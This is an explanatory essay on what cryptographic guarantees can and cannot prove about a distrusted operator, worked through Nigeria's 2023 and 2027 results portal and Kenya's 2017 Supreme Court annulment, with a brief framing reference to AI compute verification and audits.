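# Why technical guarantees may not create trust in a distrusted operator: elections, AI compute and AI audits

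## What does a technical guarantee prove, and who must still be believed?

A technical guarantee is a property that a record or system has because of how it works, not because someone promises it. For example, if anyone edits a digitally signed file, the signature stops matching. Institutions that people suspect of cheating often turn to such guarantees. Kenya's election commission sent results electronically to central servers in 2017, and Nigeria's set up a public website for images of polling-place results before the 2023 election. Losing candidates still took both elections to court. Researchers now propose similar tools for artificial intelligence, to check what the owners of AI chips use them for (compute verification) and to let outsiders audit the companies that build AI systems.

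The operator is the institution that runs the system whose output is in doubt, such as an election commission, a data-centre owner or an AI developer. The verifier is the person or body that checks the operator's claim. An arrangement is self-reporting when the operator chooses, produces or hands over the evidence about its own conduct. A trust assumption is something that must be true for a guarantee to mean what people think it means, but that the guarantee does not prove.

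The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argued that even elaborate precautions against cheating ultimately rest on trust in somebody, because no guarantee is complete. When auditors check accounts, for example, someone still has to judge the auditors.

It helps to ask separately whether a disputed record is correct, whether people believe it, and whether anyone has the power to act on it. Cryptography addresses only part of the first question.

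### What the common tools establish

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a public formula that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces 256 binary digits. Changing one pixel of a photograph produces a completely different string. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding such a pair with SHA-256 would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but not who made them or whether their contents are true.

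A signer creates a *digital signature* on a file using a secret number called the private key. Anyone can check the signature using the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. To conclude that the officer at a particular polling place signed it, one must also assume that the key belongs to that officer and that nobody else has a copy. If an election commission generates and stores the private keys of all its officers, it can sign as any of them.

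With a *commitment*, the operator publishes a fingerprint, or hash, of some data early and the data later, so that anyone can detect a change made in between. If the data have few possible values, an outsider can hash every one and see which matches. For example, a polling place with 312 ballots, two candidates and some spoiled papers has only 49,141 possible results. The operator therefore adds a long random number *r*, publishes H(result, *r*), where H is the hash formula, and reveals both the result and *r* later. Until then, the fingerprint hides the result, and the operator can't change it without being detected. But the operator could have committed to a false result, so a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the result is correct.

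A *log* is a list of events in the order in which someone or something entered them. In a tamper-evident log each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

An edit to entry 40 then changes every fingerprint from the fortieth on. This exposes the edit only if someone outside saved one of those fingerprints beforehand, because an operator with the only copy of the log can edit entry 40 and recompute the rest in seconds. The chain also cannot reveal an event that was never logged.

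*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about what software or hardware it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes a device that produces "believable information about itself" so that a remote party can decide whether to trust it. Typically, a chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, and a verifier compares the hash with a list of approved versions. This requires stronger trust assumptions here: that the manufacturer has kept its keys safe, that nobody with physical access to the chip has extracted one, and that the approved software does what its reviewers think it does.

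### One result, from the ballot box to the national total

In an invented country with 1,000 polling places, two candidates, Amber and Blue, are standing for election. At Mill Street school, the presiding officer opens the box and counts 312 ballot papers: 187 for Amber, 118 for Blue and 7 spoiled. But 80 of Amber's papers came from a bundle that a helper pushed into the box at lunchtime. The real voters preferred Blue by 118 to 107. The officer has counted the papers correctly, and there is no digital record yet for a hash or a signature to protect.

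The officer copies the figures onto the result form, which records the votes counted at one polling place, and signs it along with the parties' representatives (their agents). Barring forgery, the signatures show that these people put their names to 187 and 118, but not that they were watching the ballot box at lunchtime or felt free to refuse to sign.

Next the officer photographs the form with a tablet, which hashes the image, signs the hash and adds the time. If anyone later edits the image so that 118 becomes 18, the signature check fails. But if the officer had filled in a second form in the car and photographed that one instead, the tablet would have produced an equally valid signature. Attestation could confirm that the tablet was running the approved program, but that program would sign a photograph of either form. The recorded time also depends on whoever set the clock.

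The tablet sends the image to a results portal, a public website showing images of result forms. Anyone can download the image, recompute the hash and check the signature to confirm that the portal is displaying what the tablet captured. The next morning the portal holds 960 images, and all of them pass these checks. No one can tell from the hashes what happened at the other 40 polling places, whose officers may be out of network range or may have withheld the forms. A voter can't even tell that 40 images are missing without a list of polling places that the commission published before the vote.

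The remaining step is collation, in which officials add up polling-place results in stages to reach a national total. If every form is online and legible, anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat the sum, so an official who enters Blue's 118 as 18 runs a real risk of being caught. A signature on the total adds little, since it shows only that the commission announced that number. Here Amber leads by 3,100 votes on the 960 forms, but the 40 polling places whose forms are missing have 12,000 registered voters. No outsider has seen those missing forms, and they could decide the winner.

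Cryptography can show that a record hasn't changed since it was captured, but not that the record was true at the time or that every record was captured.

Incidents like the lunchtime bundle happen in real elections. The African Union (2025) sent 72 observers to Tanzania's general election of 29 October 2025, and they visited 352 polling stations. At several, officials gave voters more than one ballot paper, mostly where only the presidential ballot box was in use and no party agents seemed to be present. Some people voted without anyone checking their names against the register. At some stations the ballot counts did not tally, and officials asked several observers to leave before counting ended. The mission did not estimate how many votes this affected. But a correctly signed photograph of a form from such a station would still have preserved a false figure.

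Comparing the 232 names ticked off in the register with the 312 papers in the box would expose the fraud at Mill Street, and doing so needs no computer. Someone outside the commission has to be in the room to make that comparison and leave with an independent copy, meaning a record of the same event made at the source and held by someone the operator does not control. A rival party's agent can do this with a phone. An independent copy of the form alone would not have been enough, because it would show the same 187.

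### Who can run the check

A Blue supporter can test the portal image at home. The server log may rest on the same mathematics, but if only the commission can open it, the supporter must still decide whether to believe the commission's claim that the log is intact. This is why access to the Kenyan commission's servers became a point of dispute in 2017.

Whether attestation requires trust in the operator depends on who runs the verifier. The IETF document distinguishes the device, the verifier that checks its evidence against a policy, and the "relying party" that uses the verdict. The scheme does not require the verifier to be independent of the device's owner. If an election commission owns the tablets, writes the list of approved software and runs the verifier, a voter who is told that all the tablets are genuine must trust the commission at every step. If a university or an opposition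 party runs the verifier with a policy it has examined, people who would not believe the commission may accept that the same tablets are genuine.

Voters may be able to check a guarantee in principle, but hardly any will ever compute a hash. The rest will hear from a party, a newspaper or a relative that somebody did, and they need a reason to believe that person. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill made a related complaint about public accountability, that a system may improve how institutions behave and still undermine trust in them if outsiders get no evidence they can use.

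### High trust is not the goal

Trust, which surveys measure, is people's belief that the operator will act properly. Trustworthiness is whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property.

*Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) analysed interviews that Afrobarometer, a pan-African survey network, conducted in 2024 and 2025. On average across 37 countries, 38% of people trusted their national electoral body "somewhat" or "a lot", while 57% trusted it "just a little" or not at all. Trust was lower in Nigeria (16%) and Kenya (36%), and highest in Tanzania (79%).

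Afrobarometer's *Summary of results* (2025) for Tanzania gives the fieldwork dates as 22 June to 24 July 2024. (The text of the 37-country analysis gives August and September, but its table of dates agrees with June and July.) African Union observers concluded that the election held about fifteen months later did not meet the Union's standards, and Malephane and colleagues also note reports of widespread manipulation, intimidation and violence. Officials declared the sitting president the winner with 97.66% of the vote, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tanzania and the African Union’s Blind Spots on Democratic Backsliding* (2025).

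In Botswana, by contrast, only 35% of people trusted the electoral body in July 2024, yet that October the opposition unseated the party that had long governed. That result is hard to reconcile with a commission that rigs elections for the government, though it does not prove that every count was honest. On the survey figures alone, Tanzania's commission would have seemed the more trustworthy of the two.

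The comparison with Tanzania needs some care. Respondents in 2024 were judging the 2020 national election, since the next had not yet happened, and 84% rated it as free and fair or nearly so. Some may also have kept their doubts to themselves, since 47% said the government had sent the interviewer and only 27% named Afrobarometer or its local partner.

That matters because people in the more autocratic African countries answered politically sensitive questions differently when they thought the government was behind the survey. *The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg 2017) found this by comparing more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries. In Guinea in 2013, 56% of those who suspected the government reported "a lot" of trust in the president, against 31% of the rest. In democratic Ghana the gap was four points. The method cannot measure total self-censorship, so there is no way to correct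 the 79%, which probably overstates sincere confidence. The survey that produced the 79% also contains hints of reservations, since 46% wanted to end the president's power to appoint the commissioners and 42% wanted to keep it.

Tanzania also shows that having evidence is separate from having the power to act on it. The African Union mission pointed out that the country's constitution bars any court challenge to a presidential result. An opposition party with a complete set of independent copies could have persuaded the public but could not have used them to challenge the result in court.

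O'Neill argues that raising trust is the wrong goal for a technical guarantee, though an operator under suspicion naturally wants it. The number of people who trust an institution is poor evidence of whether they should, and she thinks audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. A useful guarantee makes an operator easier to trust if it deserves trust and harder to trust if it doesn't. If Tanzanians had been able to compare ticked names with ballot papers at each station, the check would probably have worked by lowering confidence in the commission.

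## What happened to Nigeria's results portal in 2023, and what has changed for 2027?

Nigeria's Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) had promised to put every polling place's result form online on the night of the presidential election of 25 February 2023. For several hours the website accepted no presidential forms, and about a quarter were still missing when INEC announced the winner. Trust in INEC was already low before this failure, at 23% in Afrobarometer's 2022 survey, and it fell to 16% in 2024. The failure may have contributed to the drop, but the two surveys can't separate its effect from that of a disputed count and months of court hearings.

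### From the ballot box to the website

In 2023 Nigeria had 176,846 polling places, called polling units, with an average of 529 registered voters each. Officials checked voters' identity with the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), a tablet-like device that compares a fingerprint or a face with records stored on it. After voting ended, officials counted the ballots by hand. The presiding officer wrote the totals on the result form, Form EC8A, and signed it. Any party agents present also signed it.

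According to INEC's *Report of the 2023 General Election* (2024), the officer then photographed the form with the BVAS device and sent the picture to the INEC Result Viewing portal (IReV). The officer also had to write the result on a poster, popularly called "the people's result", and paste it on a wall at the polling unit.

Officials could collate the results from the paper forms without the portal. They added up the figures by ward (there were 8,809), then by local government area, then by state. University vice-chancellors brought the state totals to Abuja, where INEC added them into a national result.

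The system offered real protections, all of them procedural. INEC cancelled results that showed more votes than the number of voters the BVAS had accredited. Signatures tied named people to each form. The poster, and the copies that presiding officers had to give to party agents, were records outside INEC's control. The portal also let a party office in Lagos download a form from a village in Borno soon after the count, and INEC could not then replace the picture without the party noticing.

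None of this involved cryptography. INEC's description of the upload mentions a scanned form and a public website, but no digital signature on the scan and no published hash. An encrypted internet connection would protect the scan on its way to the server, but outsiders could not use it to check the scan afterwards.

This would matter if, for example, the Lagos party downloaded a form on Saturday and found different figures on the portal on Wednesday. INEC could reply that the party had doctored its copy. If the device had signed the picture of the form, and INEC had published the device's public key before the vote, anyone could confirm that the party's copy came from the device.

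Without signatures, much of the portal's value depended on timing. A picture that appears before collation officers add up the results limits the totals they can record. If it appears four days later, a suspicious reader may wonder whether someone prepared it to fit the total.

### 25 February to 1 March 2023

Presiding officers began uploading forms around 4 p.m. Forms from the Senate and House of Representatives elections, held the same day, uploaded successfully, but the server returned an error each time officers tried to upload a presidential form.

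INEC says the first successful presidential upload was at 8.55 p.m. The European Union's observation mission said uploads started at about 10 p.m. Both could be right if INEC recorded when the server accepted a file and the observers recorded when forms appeared on the website. INEC holds the server records that would settle this.

By noon on 26 February, about 20% of the presidential forms were online. INEC declared Bola Tinubu of the governing All Progressives Congress (APC) the winner early on 1 March, when about a quarter of the forms were still not online. Many of the posted forms were illegible.

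Results from roughly 44,000 polling units, a quarter of the total, were missing from the portal on the day the winner was announced. If those units were typical, they held some 6 million of the roughly 24 million valid votes. Tinubu led the runner-up, Atiku Abubakar of the People's Democratic Party, by about 1.8 million, so nobody could have confirmed the winner from the portal alone that day.

Later they could, at least roughly, because INEC reports that 167,443 forms (94.68%) eventually went online. On the same assumption, the 9,403 units without a form would hold about 1.3 million votes, less than Tinubu's lead. However, the gaps were uneven. The portal had a form from every polling unit in Ekiti state, but from only 83.5% of units in Anambra and 85.6% in Kwara.

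### INEC's explanation, a year later

INEC gave its detailed account in February 2024, and TheCable's *‘HTTP server error’* quotes it at length. Before the election, INEC had set up 470 contests in the system: 109 for the Senate, 360 for the House of Representatives and one for the presidency. It had linked each parliamentary contest to a state, and the software used the state to create the folder where it filed the pictures. The presidential contest covers the whole country, so INEC had not linked it to a state. When a presidential form arrived, the software could not create a folder for it and returned an error.

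INEC says its staff found the fault and installed a correction that evening. By then a long queue of failed uploads had built up, and clearing it slowed the system. Each waiting form also stayed on its BVAS device until someone connected the device to the internet. Some presiding officers had already switched off their devices and left, so INEC had to contact them.

Outsiders can compare parts of this account with public facts. The error affected only the presidential forms. INEC had used the portal in 106 earlier elections, beginning with a by-election in Nasarawa state in August 2020. These were by-elections and off-cycle contests in particular constituencies, so a fault in handling a nationwide contest could have gone unnoticed.

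INEC held a rehearsal in 436 polling units on 4 February 2023, three weeks before the vote, and reported that the devices recognised voters within 20 to 30 seconds. Its account gives no result for uploading a trial presidential form. If the later explanation is right, a single such upload would have revealed the problem. The explanation is slightly more credible because it embarrasses INEC, which could have blamed hackers if it were inventing an excuse.

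But an outsider can't check why the presidential contest had no folder. Someone who wanted to hold back the presidential forms could have left the setting undone on purpose, and voters would have seen the same error. To tell a mistake from sabotage, an investigator would need the system's settings from that afternoon, a history of who had changed them, and the code used to fix the error. The annexes to INEC's report contain transport plans and election results, but no server logs. INEC also wrote that it had tightened access to the system during the repair to guard against attack, but outsiders can't check that either.

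INEC wrote that the queue and the switched-off devices caused delays, "with some of the results coming in the next day". Even if that is true, it does not explain why a quarter of the forms were still missing on the fourth day.

INEC insisted that the failure had not affected the election's credibility, the Nigerian newspaper Leadership reported. After the EU observers published their conclusions, Nigeria's presidency said in a statement carried by allAfrica that neither the EU nor anyone else had produced substantial evidence against the outcome.

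### Why a better performance in March made things worse

Nigerians voted for state governors and state assemblies on 18 March 2023, and the uploads went much better than they had for the presidential election in February. The EU observers found that this increased suspicion. Many people who had seen the February uploads fail concluded that the portal could work and that INEC had not wanted it to work the first time.

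This is the pattern we would expect if INEC's later account is true, because a governorship contest belongs to a state and the software would have had a folder for it. But INEC published the detailed explanation eleven months after the March vote. Until then, the improvement was equally consistent with an accidental fault and a deliberate one, and people who already distrusted INEC had little reason to think it was accidental.

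### What the forms and the parallel count showed

Although the portal was late and incomplete, it let outsiders find an apparent discrepancy in the official results. In Rivers state, INEC's official result gave Tinubu 231,591 votes and Peter Obi of the Labour Party 175,071. Several news and civil society organisations added up the results on the portal's forms, and TheCable reported that Obi appeared to have won the state by about 100,000 votes. The Nigerian website Pluboard reported that the BBC and the newspaper Premium Times were among those whose tallies put Labour ahead.

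Missing forms are unlikely to explain the difference between the unofficial tallies and the official result in Rivers. The portal lacked 893 of the state's 6,866 forms. To turn a deficit of 100,000 into the official lead of 56,520, Tinubu would have needed a net gain of more than 150,000 votes in those 893 units, or about 175 in each. Statewide, the two candidates together averaged only 59 votes per unit in the official figures. More likely, someone changed the figures between the polling units and the state total, though illegible or false forms on the portal could also have distorted the unofficial tallies.

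Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civic group, separately estimated the result through a parallel vote tabulation, in which observers report results from a random sample of polling units. According to National Daily's *Results collation*, 3,014 observers took part. Yiaga estimated that Tinubu had won between 34.4% and 37.4% of the national vote, and INEC's figure was 36.6%. The official shares of the other leading candidates also fell within Yiaga's ranges.

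In Rivers, Yiaga's sample put Labour at about 51%, give or take 11 points, but INEC's figure was 33%. Yiaga also found the official result in Imo state inconsistent with its sample. TheCable had named Rivers as the only state with a major discrepancy on the portal, so the parallel count picked up a problem in Imo that readers of the portal had apparently missed.

This evidence supports the national winner but casts serious doubt on the figures for at least one state, Rivers. Correcting them would not have come close to closing the national gap of 1.8 million votes. INEC's total for Rivers still stood, because nobody was obliged to correct a discrepancy once it was published.

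### What the Supreme Court decided

Abubakar and Obi both challenged the result, and the Supreme Court dismissed their appeals in October 2023. It held that the portal was for the public to view results and was not part of the collation system. A failure to upload forms was therefore not in itself a reason to annul the election. The judges accepted, however, that such a failure could reduce voters' confidence.

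The Electoral Act 2022, then in force, helps to explain the ruling because it let INEC decide how to transmit results. INEC had chosen to publish the forms online, but the official count was still done on paper, and a petitioner had to show that the paper count was wrong. Voters had seen the portal as their protection against a false total, but in law it was closer to a public information service.

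### A new chairman and a better survey result

Joash Amupitan became INEC's chairman in October 2025. In a speech in London on 12 November 2026, which INEC (2026) summarised on its website, he said the commission had "not yet fully recovered" from the loss of trust caused by the events of 2023. His case for trusting INEC now rests mainly on its record in smaller elections. Anambra's 2021 governorship contest took about five days to conclude, but INEC declared the 2025 result the day after the vote. By 8 p.m. on election day, it had put 98% of the polling-unit results online, according to Channels TV's *Anambra Poll* (2025), which cites Yiaga.

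Independent evidence supports part of this case. Voice of Nigeria reported that in a 2026 governorship election, the first major one under the new electoral law, Yiaga found that the official result fell within the range from its own observation. But all these contests took place within a single state or a smaller area, as did the elections that INEC ran on the portal before February 2023.

A Yiaga survey in December 2025 produced a figure of 45%, compared with Afrobarometer's 16%, but the two surveys used different questions, so the figures do not show how much trust has grown. Afrobarometer's 16% leaves out everyone who trusts INEC "just a little". A question that is easier to agree with, or one about a coming election rather than the institution, can give a much higher number even if nobody has changed their mind. Yiaga's survey also came soon after Amupitan's appointment and a smooth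 election in Anambra, so some of the difference may reflect a real rise in trust, but only repeating the same question could show how much.

### What the Electoral Act 2026 requires

Section 60(3) of the Electoral Act 2026 requires presiding officers to send each polling unit's result to the portal electronically. According to Leadership, Yiaga argues that this turns the portal from a viewing platform into an official legal record. If Nigeria's courts agree, the change would answer the Supreme Court's main point in 2023. The requirement reduces reliance on INEC, because officials can no longer treat publication as optional and a losing candidate could challenge as unlawful any total that contradicts the portal.

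As an exception to this duty, officials may collate from the signed paper form if transmission fails because of a "communication failure", which the Act does not define. A lack of mobile signal would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a flat battery or a device that someone had switched off would. The February 2023 fault would also be hard to classify, because the network was working but INEC's own server rejected the forms.

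Where officials use the exception, voters must again rely on the paper route and on INEC's word that communication failed. An official who wants to alter a result has a motive to falsely report a failure. Before the vote, INEC could publish a list of polling units without network coverage, so that a reported failure anywhere else would stand out.

### A filter that hides bad forms

INEC has also introduced an electronic version of the result form, EEC8A, and its system blocks an upload when the figures do not match. During a rehearsal in November 2026, it tested optical character recognition, software that reads writing from a picture, to check that uploaded results matched those produced at the polling units. INEC's chairman, Amupitan, said in London that a result that is inaccurate at the polling unit "will not go to IReV at all". He also promised that "the moment a result appears on IReV,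 citizens can trust what they see".

The filter should catch honest mistakes. A presiding officer who writes 81 instead of 18 may get a warning while the party agents are still present and can agree on the correction. In 2023 INEC let forms showing more votes than accredited voters onto the portal, and it has good reason to want fewer of them.

But the filter means that anyone who suspects INEC must take more on trust. The faulty forms in 2023 were evidence, because anyone could see that something had gone wrong at a particular polling unit. Under the new arrangement, an outsider would see only that a form was missing, and one more possible reason would be that the software had rejected it. INEC writes the rules for rejection and runs the software. If it also published every rejected form, with the reason and the time, outsiders would lose no evidence because of the filter.

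allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) describes a different objection from the African Democratic Congress (ADC), an opposition party. In the party's example, a BVAS device accredits 113 voters and officials count 108 ballots. If someone later changes the figures to 740 and 735, the result contains 627 extra votes, but it looks as plausible as before because the difference between the figures is still five. The party stressed that this was an illustration and that it was not accusing anyone of doing it.

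The objection is reasonable, because comparing two numbers is useful only if the same person can't change both. INEC could largely answer it by publishing each device's accreditation total when voting closes, which would commit it to that number before anyone counts a ballot. INEC has promised to publish accreditation figures alongside Form EC8A, and Leadership reports that Yiaga has urged it to keep that promise.

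Another weakness in the plan is that the filter works only at the polling unit. INEC's chairman, Amupitan, says a review after 2023 traced the worst failures to collation centres, but that accurate forms will make collation "a transparent formality". In Rivers, however, the forms already on the portal seem to have shown a different winner from the collated total, and a filter on uploads would not have changed that. Yiaga has asked INEC to publish the ward and local government totals on the portal as well. This would reduce reliance on INEC more than the filter does, because anyone could then see at which stage a total stopped matching the forms it was compiled from.

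### A promise about metadata

A digital photograph can contain metadata, such as when and where it was taken and with what device. The ADC examined 37,712 result sheets INEC had put on the portal during the November rehearsal and found no visible camera, time or location data. The party acknowledged that this did not prove anyone had altered the originals, but said Nigerians should not have to assume that evidence "exists somewhere out of sight".

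Lawrence Bayode, INEC's director of information technology, responded on television. NigerianEye's *‘I’d be a fool to remove it’* (2026) reports that he said INEC had captured the metadata and kept it on its own systems, and had promised to make it public only for the general election. He added that INEC needs the data to know where results come from.

Bayode also gave a good argument for publishing the metadata. In 2023 it was visible, and people outside INEC used it to report that someone had uploaded results from a private home. Public metadata therefore reduces reliance on INEC, because journalists, and not only INEC, can compare a form's location with that of the polling unit.

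Public metadata does not prove where an officer took a picture, because anyone with free software can change the time and place stored in an ordinary photograph. It would be much stronger evidence if the device signed the picture and its metadata together. So far INEC has promised not to tamper with the data, but that promise reassures people only as far as they trust INEC.

### The rehearsal of 28 November 2026

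INEC held a nationwide mock exercise seven weeks before the presidential vote, scheduled for 16 January 2027. The exercise used 17,676 polling units, two in each ward. That is about a tenth of the total and forty times as many as in the 2023 rehearsal. Amupitan had said it would simulate the presidential election and test electronic transmission as well as accreditation. This plan was a direct response to 2023, when a trial presidential upload would probably have exposed the fault.

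Itua (2026), in *2027*, collected reports from across the country and concluded that the devices and the portal had largely performed well. Yiaga, which observed 300 of the polling units according to allAfrica, judged that the BVAS had "functioned optimally" there. But Eboesomi (2026), in *2027*, reported from Yiaga's findings that some devices failed to scan or upload result sheets despite repeated attempts. Officials would need to know what to do if that happened in January, particularly if the filter had rejected the form.

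Very few people turned up, so the rehearsal provides little evidence of how the system handles crowds. In one polling unit in Kano, eight of 736 registered voters had taken part when Itua's colleagues visited, and in another, four of 546 had. Many residents in several states did not know the exercise was happening.

Iriekpen (2026), in *Nigeria*, reports that Yiaga found only 8,791 wards in the portal's settings, although the exercise was meant to cover 8,838. The portal also listed 176,846 polling units, 453 fewer than INEC's official figure of 177,299. The portal's figure exactly matches the number of polling units in 2023, which suggests that INEC had not updated the list. Yiaga warned that results from the excluded areas might not reach the portal. This would resemble the 2023 fault on a smaller scale, because the system would have nowhere to put the forms it received.

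That discovery is the clearest example of the rehearsal reducing reliance on INEC. People outside the commission could count the entries, compare them with a published total and report the error in time to correct it. They did not need access to a server or to trust INEC's claims about its software.

Yiaga also saw presiding officers connecting BVAS devices to the internet through personal mobile phones, and warned that this was a security risk. A digital signature would help against tampering here, but the phone's owner could still stop the picture from being sent.

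Digital signatures would also have helped INEC against an impostor. Soon after the exercise, a website called the Nigeria Election Intelligence System published supposed results showing one presidential candidate leading with more than five million votes. allAfrica reported that INEC disowned the site and called the figures false. Five million votes would mean more than 280 for that candidate in every participating polling unit, which is not credible given how few people came. A false total may be more believable in January. If INEC signed its genuine results, newspapers and parties could reject a fake within minutes, provided they already knew which public key was INEC's.

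Political parties complain that INEC left them out. The chairman of the Inter-Party Advisory Council, which represents them, said INEC had held the mock election without adequate consultation or voter education, according to Suleiman (2026), in *IPAC accuses INEC of sidelining parties during mock election*. This matters because party agents are best placed to leave each polling unit with an independent copy of the result, and they need practice too.

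The ADC has gone further and asked INEC for the complete records from the rehearsal: the accreditation data, the signed forms, the upload records and the trail from each polling unit to the ward total. It also wants an independent technical audit before the election. Some of this is ordinary campaigning by a party that may soon want to contest a result. Still, granting the request would be reasonable. No office depended on the rehearsal votes, so INEC could let its critics look for faults without putting a real result in doubt.

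On 29 November the ADC gave INEC 14 days, until 13 December, to publish a corrected list of wards and polling units and to allow independent verification of its technology (Dunamis, 2026, *2027*). INEC's view in early December was that the rehearsal had gone well and that the full metadata would be public in January. Yiaga has asked INEC to say which result prevails if the portal and the collated total disagree. That question arose in Rivers State in 2023, and collation officers will need the answer before they start adding up the votes on 16 January.

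## Why did Kenya's court annul the 2017 election, and why did the 2022 result stand?

Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election of August 2017, although the declared winner led by 1.44 million votes. In 2022 it upheld a result with a lead of 233,000. In both cases, whether people outside the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) could check the national total against the forms from the polling stations mattered more than the size of the lead.

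### How results reached Nairobi in 2017

Each of Kenya's 40,883 polling stations had a device from the Kenya Integrated Electoral Management System (KIEMS). The device identified voters biometrically when they arrived and sent in the results at the end of the day. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017) describes how the device worked.

Officials counted the ballots by hand. The presiding officer wrote the totals on Form 34A, the result form, typed the same figures into the KIEMS device and showed the entries to the party agents. The officer then scanned the form and pressed "submit", which was supposed to send the figures and the image together to the constituency and national tallying centres.

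The paper forms took a slower route. Presiding officers carried them to the constituency centre, where a returning officer added up the results on Form 34B. There were 291 of these forms, one for each of the 290 constituencies and one for voters abroad. IEBC's chairman, Wafula Chebukati, added up the totals on a single Form 34C and declared the winner.

The Elections Act required IEBC to transmit polling-station results electronically on the prescribed form, verify them at the national centre and publish the forms on a public portal. In June 2017, the Court of Appeal ruled that the count at the polling station was final, so officials higher up could not alter it.

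As with Nigeria's portal, an image protected a station's figures best if it arrived on election night, before officials had added up the totals.

### The weeks before the vote

Violence after the disputed election of December 2007 killed more than 1,000 people. The 2017 contest between President Uhuru Kenyatta and the opposition leader Raila Odinga was again "highly emotive", according to *Kenya's annulled presidential election* (Mutuma, 2021). The commissioners of the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) had been in office for only about seven months.

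At the end of July, little more than a week before the vote, someone murdered Chris Msando, the manager in charge of IEBC's election technology. The day after the vote, Odinga alleged that hackers had used Msando's identity to enter the commission's database. The murder didn't prove that anyone had done so, and the court didn't base its decision on it. But the murder made the server login records, which only IEBC held, especially important evidence.

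Two days before the election, IEBC announced that about 11,000 polling stations had no 3G or 4G coverage and could not transmit results on site. The rules required it to publish network coverage at least 45 days before the election. The judges later noted that the list included stations in counties with fairly good roads, such as Kiambu and Kisumu. Officers there could have driven to a signal within a few hours and then sent the results in seconds.

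### A result declared before the forms were in

On 11 August IEBC declared Kenyatta the winner with 8,203,290 votes to Odinga's 6,762,224. The evening before, Chebukati had announced that more than 40,000 Forms 34A had arrived, according to a letter from Odinga's side, but IEBC staff could supply only 29,000. On 14 August IEBC's chief executive wrote that it still could not hand over the rest. The next day it admitted it had no authentic Form 34A from 5,015 polling stations, which the court said represented up to 3.5 million votes.

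That figure is an upper limit, because it implies about 700 votes at each station, the most registered voters a station could legally have. With average-sized stations and the national turnout, the missing forms would have covered about 1.9 million votes. That is still more than Kenyatta's lead, so nobody could have confirmed the winner from the forms IEBC held that day. Odinga would have needed roughly five in six of those votes to overtake Kenyatta, which is unlikely, but voters couldn't rule it out without seeing the forms.

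The IEBC answered that it had received all the Forms 34B and declared the result from them. It argued that the Court of Appeal's ruling left it no power to revise constituency totals. The Supreme Court's majority replied that the ruling stopped the chairman from changing results but did not stop him from checking them. He needed the Forms 34A to do that.

Meanwhile, television and IEBC's portal had been showing running totals built from the figures that presiding officers typed in. Some of those figures did not match the forms. IEBC's lawyer told the court that the typed figures were "statistics" with no legal status. Kenyatta's lawyer compared electronic transmission to a *matatu*, a Kenyan minibus, arguing that the passengers mattered and not the vehicle.

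The majority did not accept this defence. Officers had typed the figures from the form in front of them while party agents watched, so the figures should have matched the form. The defence protected the declared result but also hurt IEBC, because it meant telling voters that the numbers they had watched for three days did not count.

The IEBC admitted to discrepancies between Forms 34A and 34B and blamed tired officials. Lawyers defending the result said slightly over 20,000 votes were affected. Odinga's lawyer said irregularities could have affected as many as five million.

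### The order to open the servers

Odinga filed his petition on 18 August, and the court had 14 days to decide it. A week later his lawyers asked for "full and unfettered" access to servers and devices, and for the system's source code. IEBC objected that they were seeking new evidence after the deadline and that access would endanger the system's security. Lawyers for IEBC and Kenyatta also warned that any meaningful review of the software would take at least three weeks.

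On 28 August, in *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kenya gave both candidates' experts "read only" access to a long list of records, so they could view and copy them but not change anything. But the judges agreed that passwords, server locations and internet addresses should stay secret, and they refused to order access to the French company that supplied the technology. A court IT officer and two independent specialists were to supervise and report by 5 p.m. the next day.

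The specialists, the university lecturers Joseph Sevilla and Elijah Omwenga, reported that IEBC was reluctant to comply. The main gaps were as follows.

| What the court ordered | What IEBC provided |
|---|---|
| Logs of who had signed in to the servers, the KIEMS databases and the portal | Logs it had already copied to a hard disk, whose source it would not disclose |
| The location of each KIEMS device from 5 to 11 August | The locations of the polling stations |
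| Firewall details, without the software version | No internal settings, because IEBC said they would expose the system to attack |
| Certified certificates from tests of the system's defences | Uncertified documents |
| Agreements with technology partners, and a list of the software links used to exchange data with them | The agreements without the list |
| Scanned Forms 34A and 34B as transmitted, with the option to copy | Access only about two hours before the hearing closed, and never in full |

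Some of this has an innocent explanation. IEBC had little more than a day, and a technology adviser to Kenyatta's party estimated that the logs alone were about 100,000 pages. The security concern also had some merit, since the court had accepted it for passwords.

Security does not explain how IEBC handled the logs, however. The court's specialists pointed out that IEBC could have extracted them while Odinga's agents watched. That would have shown that the logs came from IEBC's servers without revealing any passwords, and it would have been no slower than preparing a hard disk in private. IEBC offered some live access at about 3.50 p.m. on 29 August, but nobody could view the logs through it. Security also does not explain why IEBC gave the locations of schools and halls when the court had asked for the locations of devices.

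The majority was too optimistic in writing that the logs would have "proved or disproved" the hacking claim. Only IEBC had held the logs, so an insider could have edited them in the three weeks since the vote. Inspection might have exposed a careless intruder, such as someone signing in as Msando after his death, but it could not have cleared IEBC completely.

### How the majority reached its decision

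Under Kenyan law, the petitioner must prove the case to a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal "beyond reasonable doubt". But once the petitioner has produced enough evidence of a breach, the electoral commission (IEBC) must rebut it or lose on that issue. The majority held that the burden had shifted to IEBC in this way. Odinga had shown that IEBC declared the result before all the forms were in, and IEBC failed to produce records it held that could show whether it had followed the law on transmission.

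Because IEBC had defied a court order, the judges said they had "no option" but to accept Odinga's claims that either outsiders had broken into the system and interfered with the data, IEBC's own officials had interfered with it, or IEBC had bungled the transmission and could not verify its own figures.

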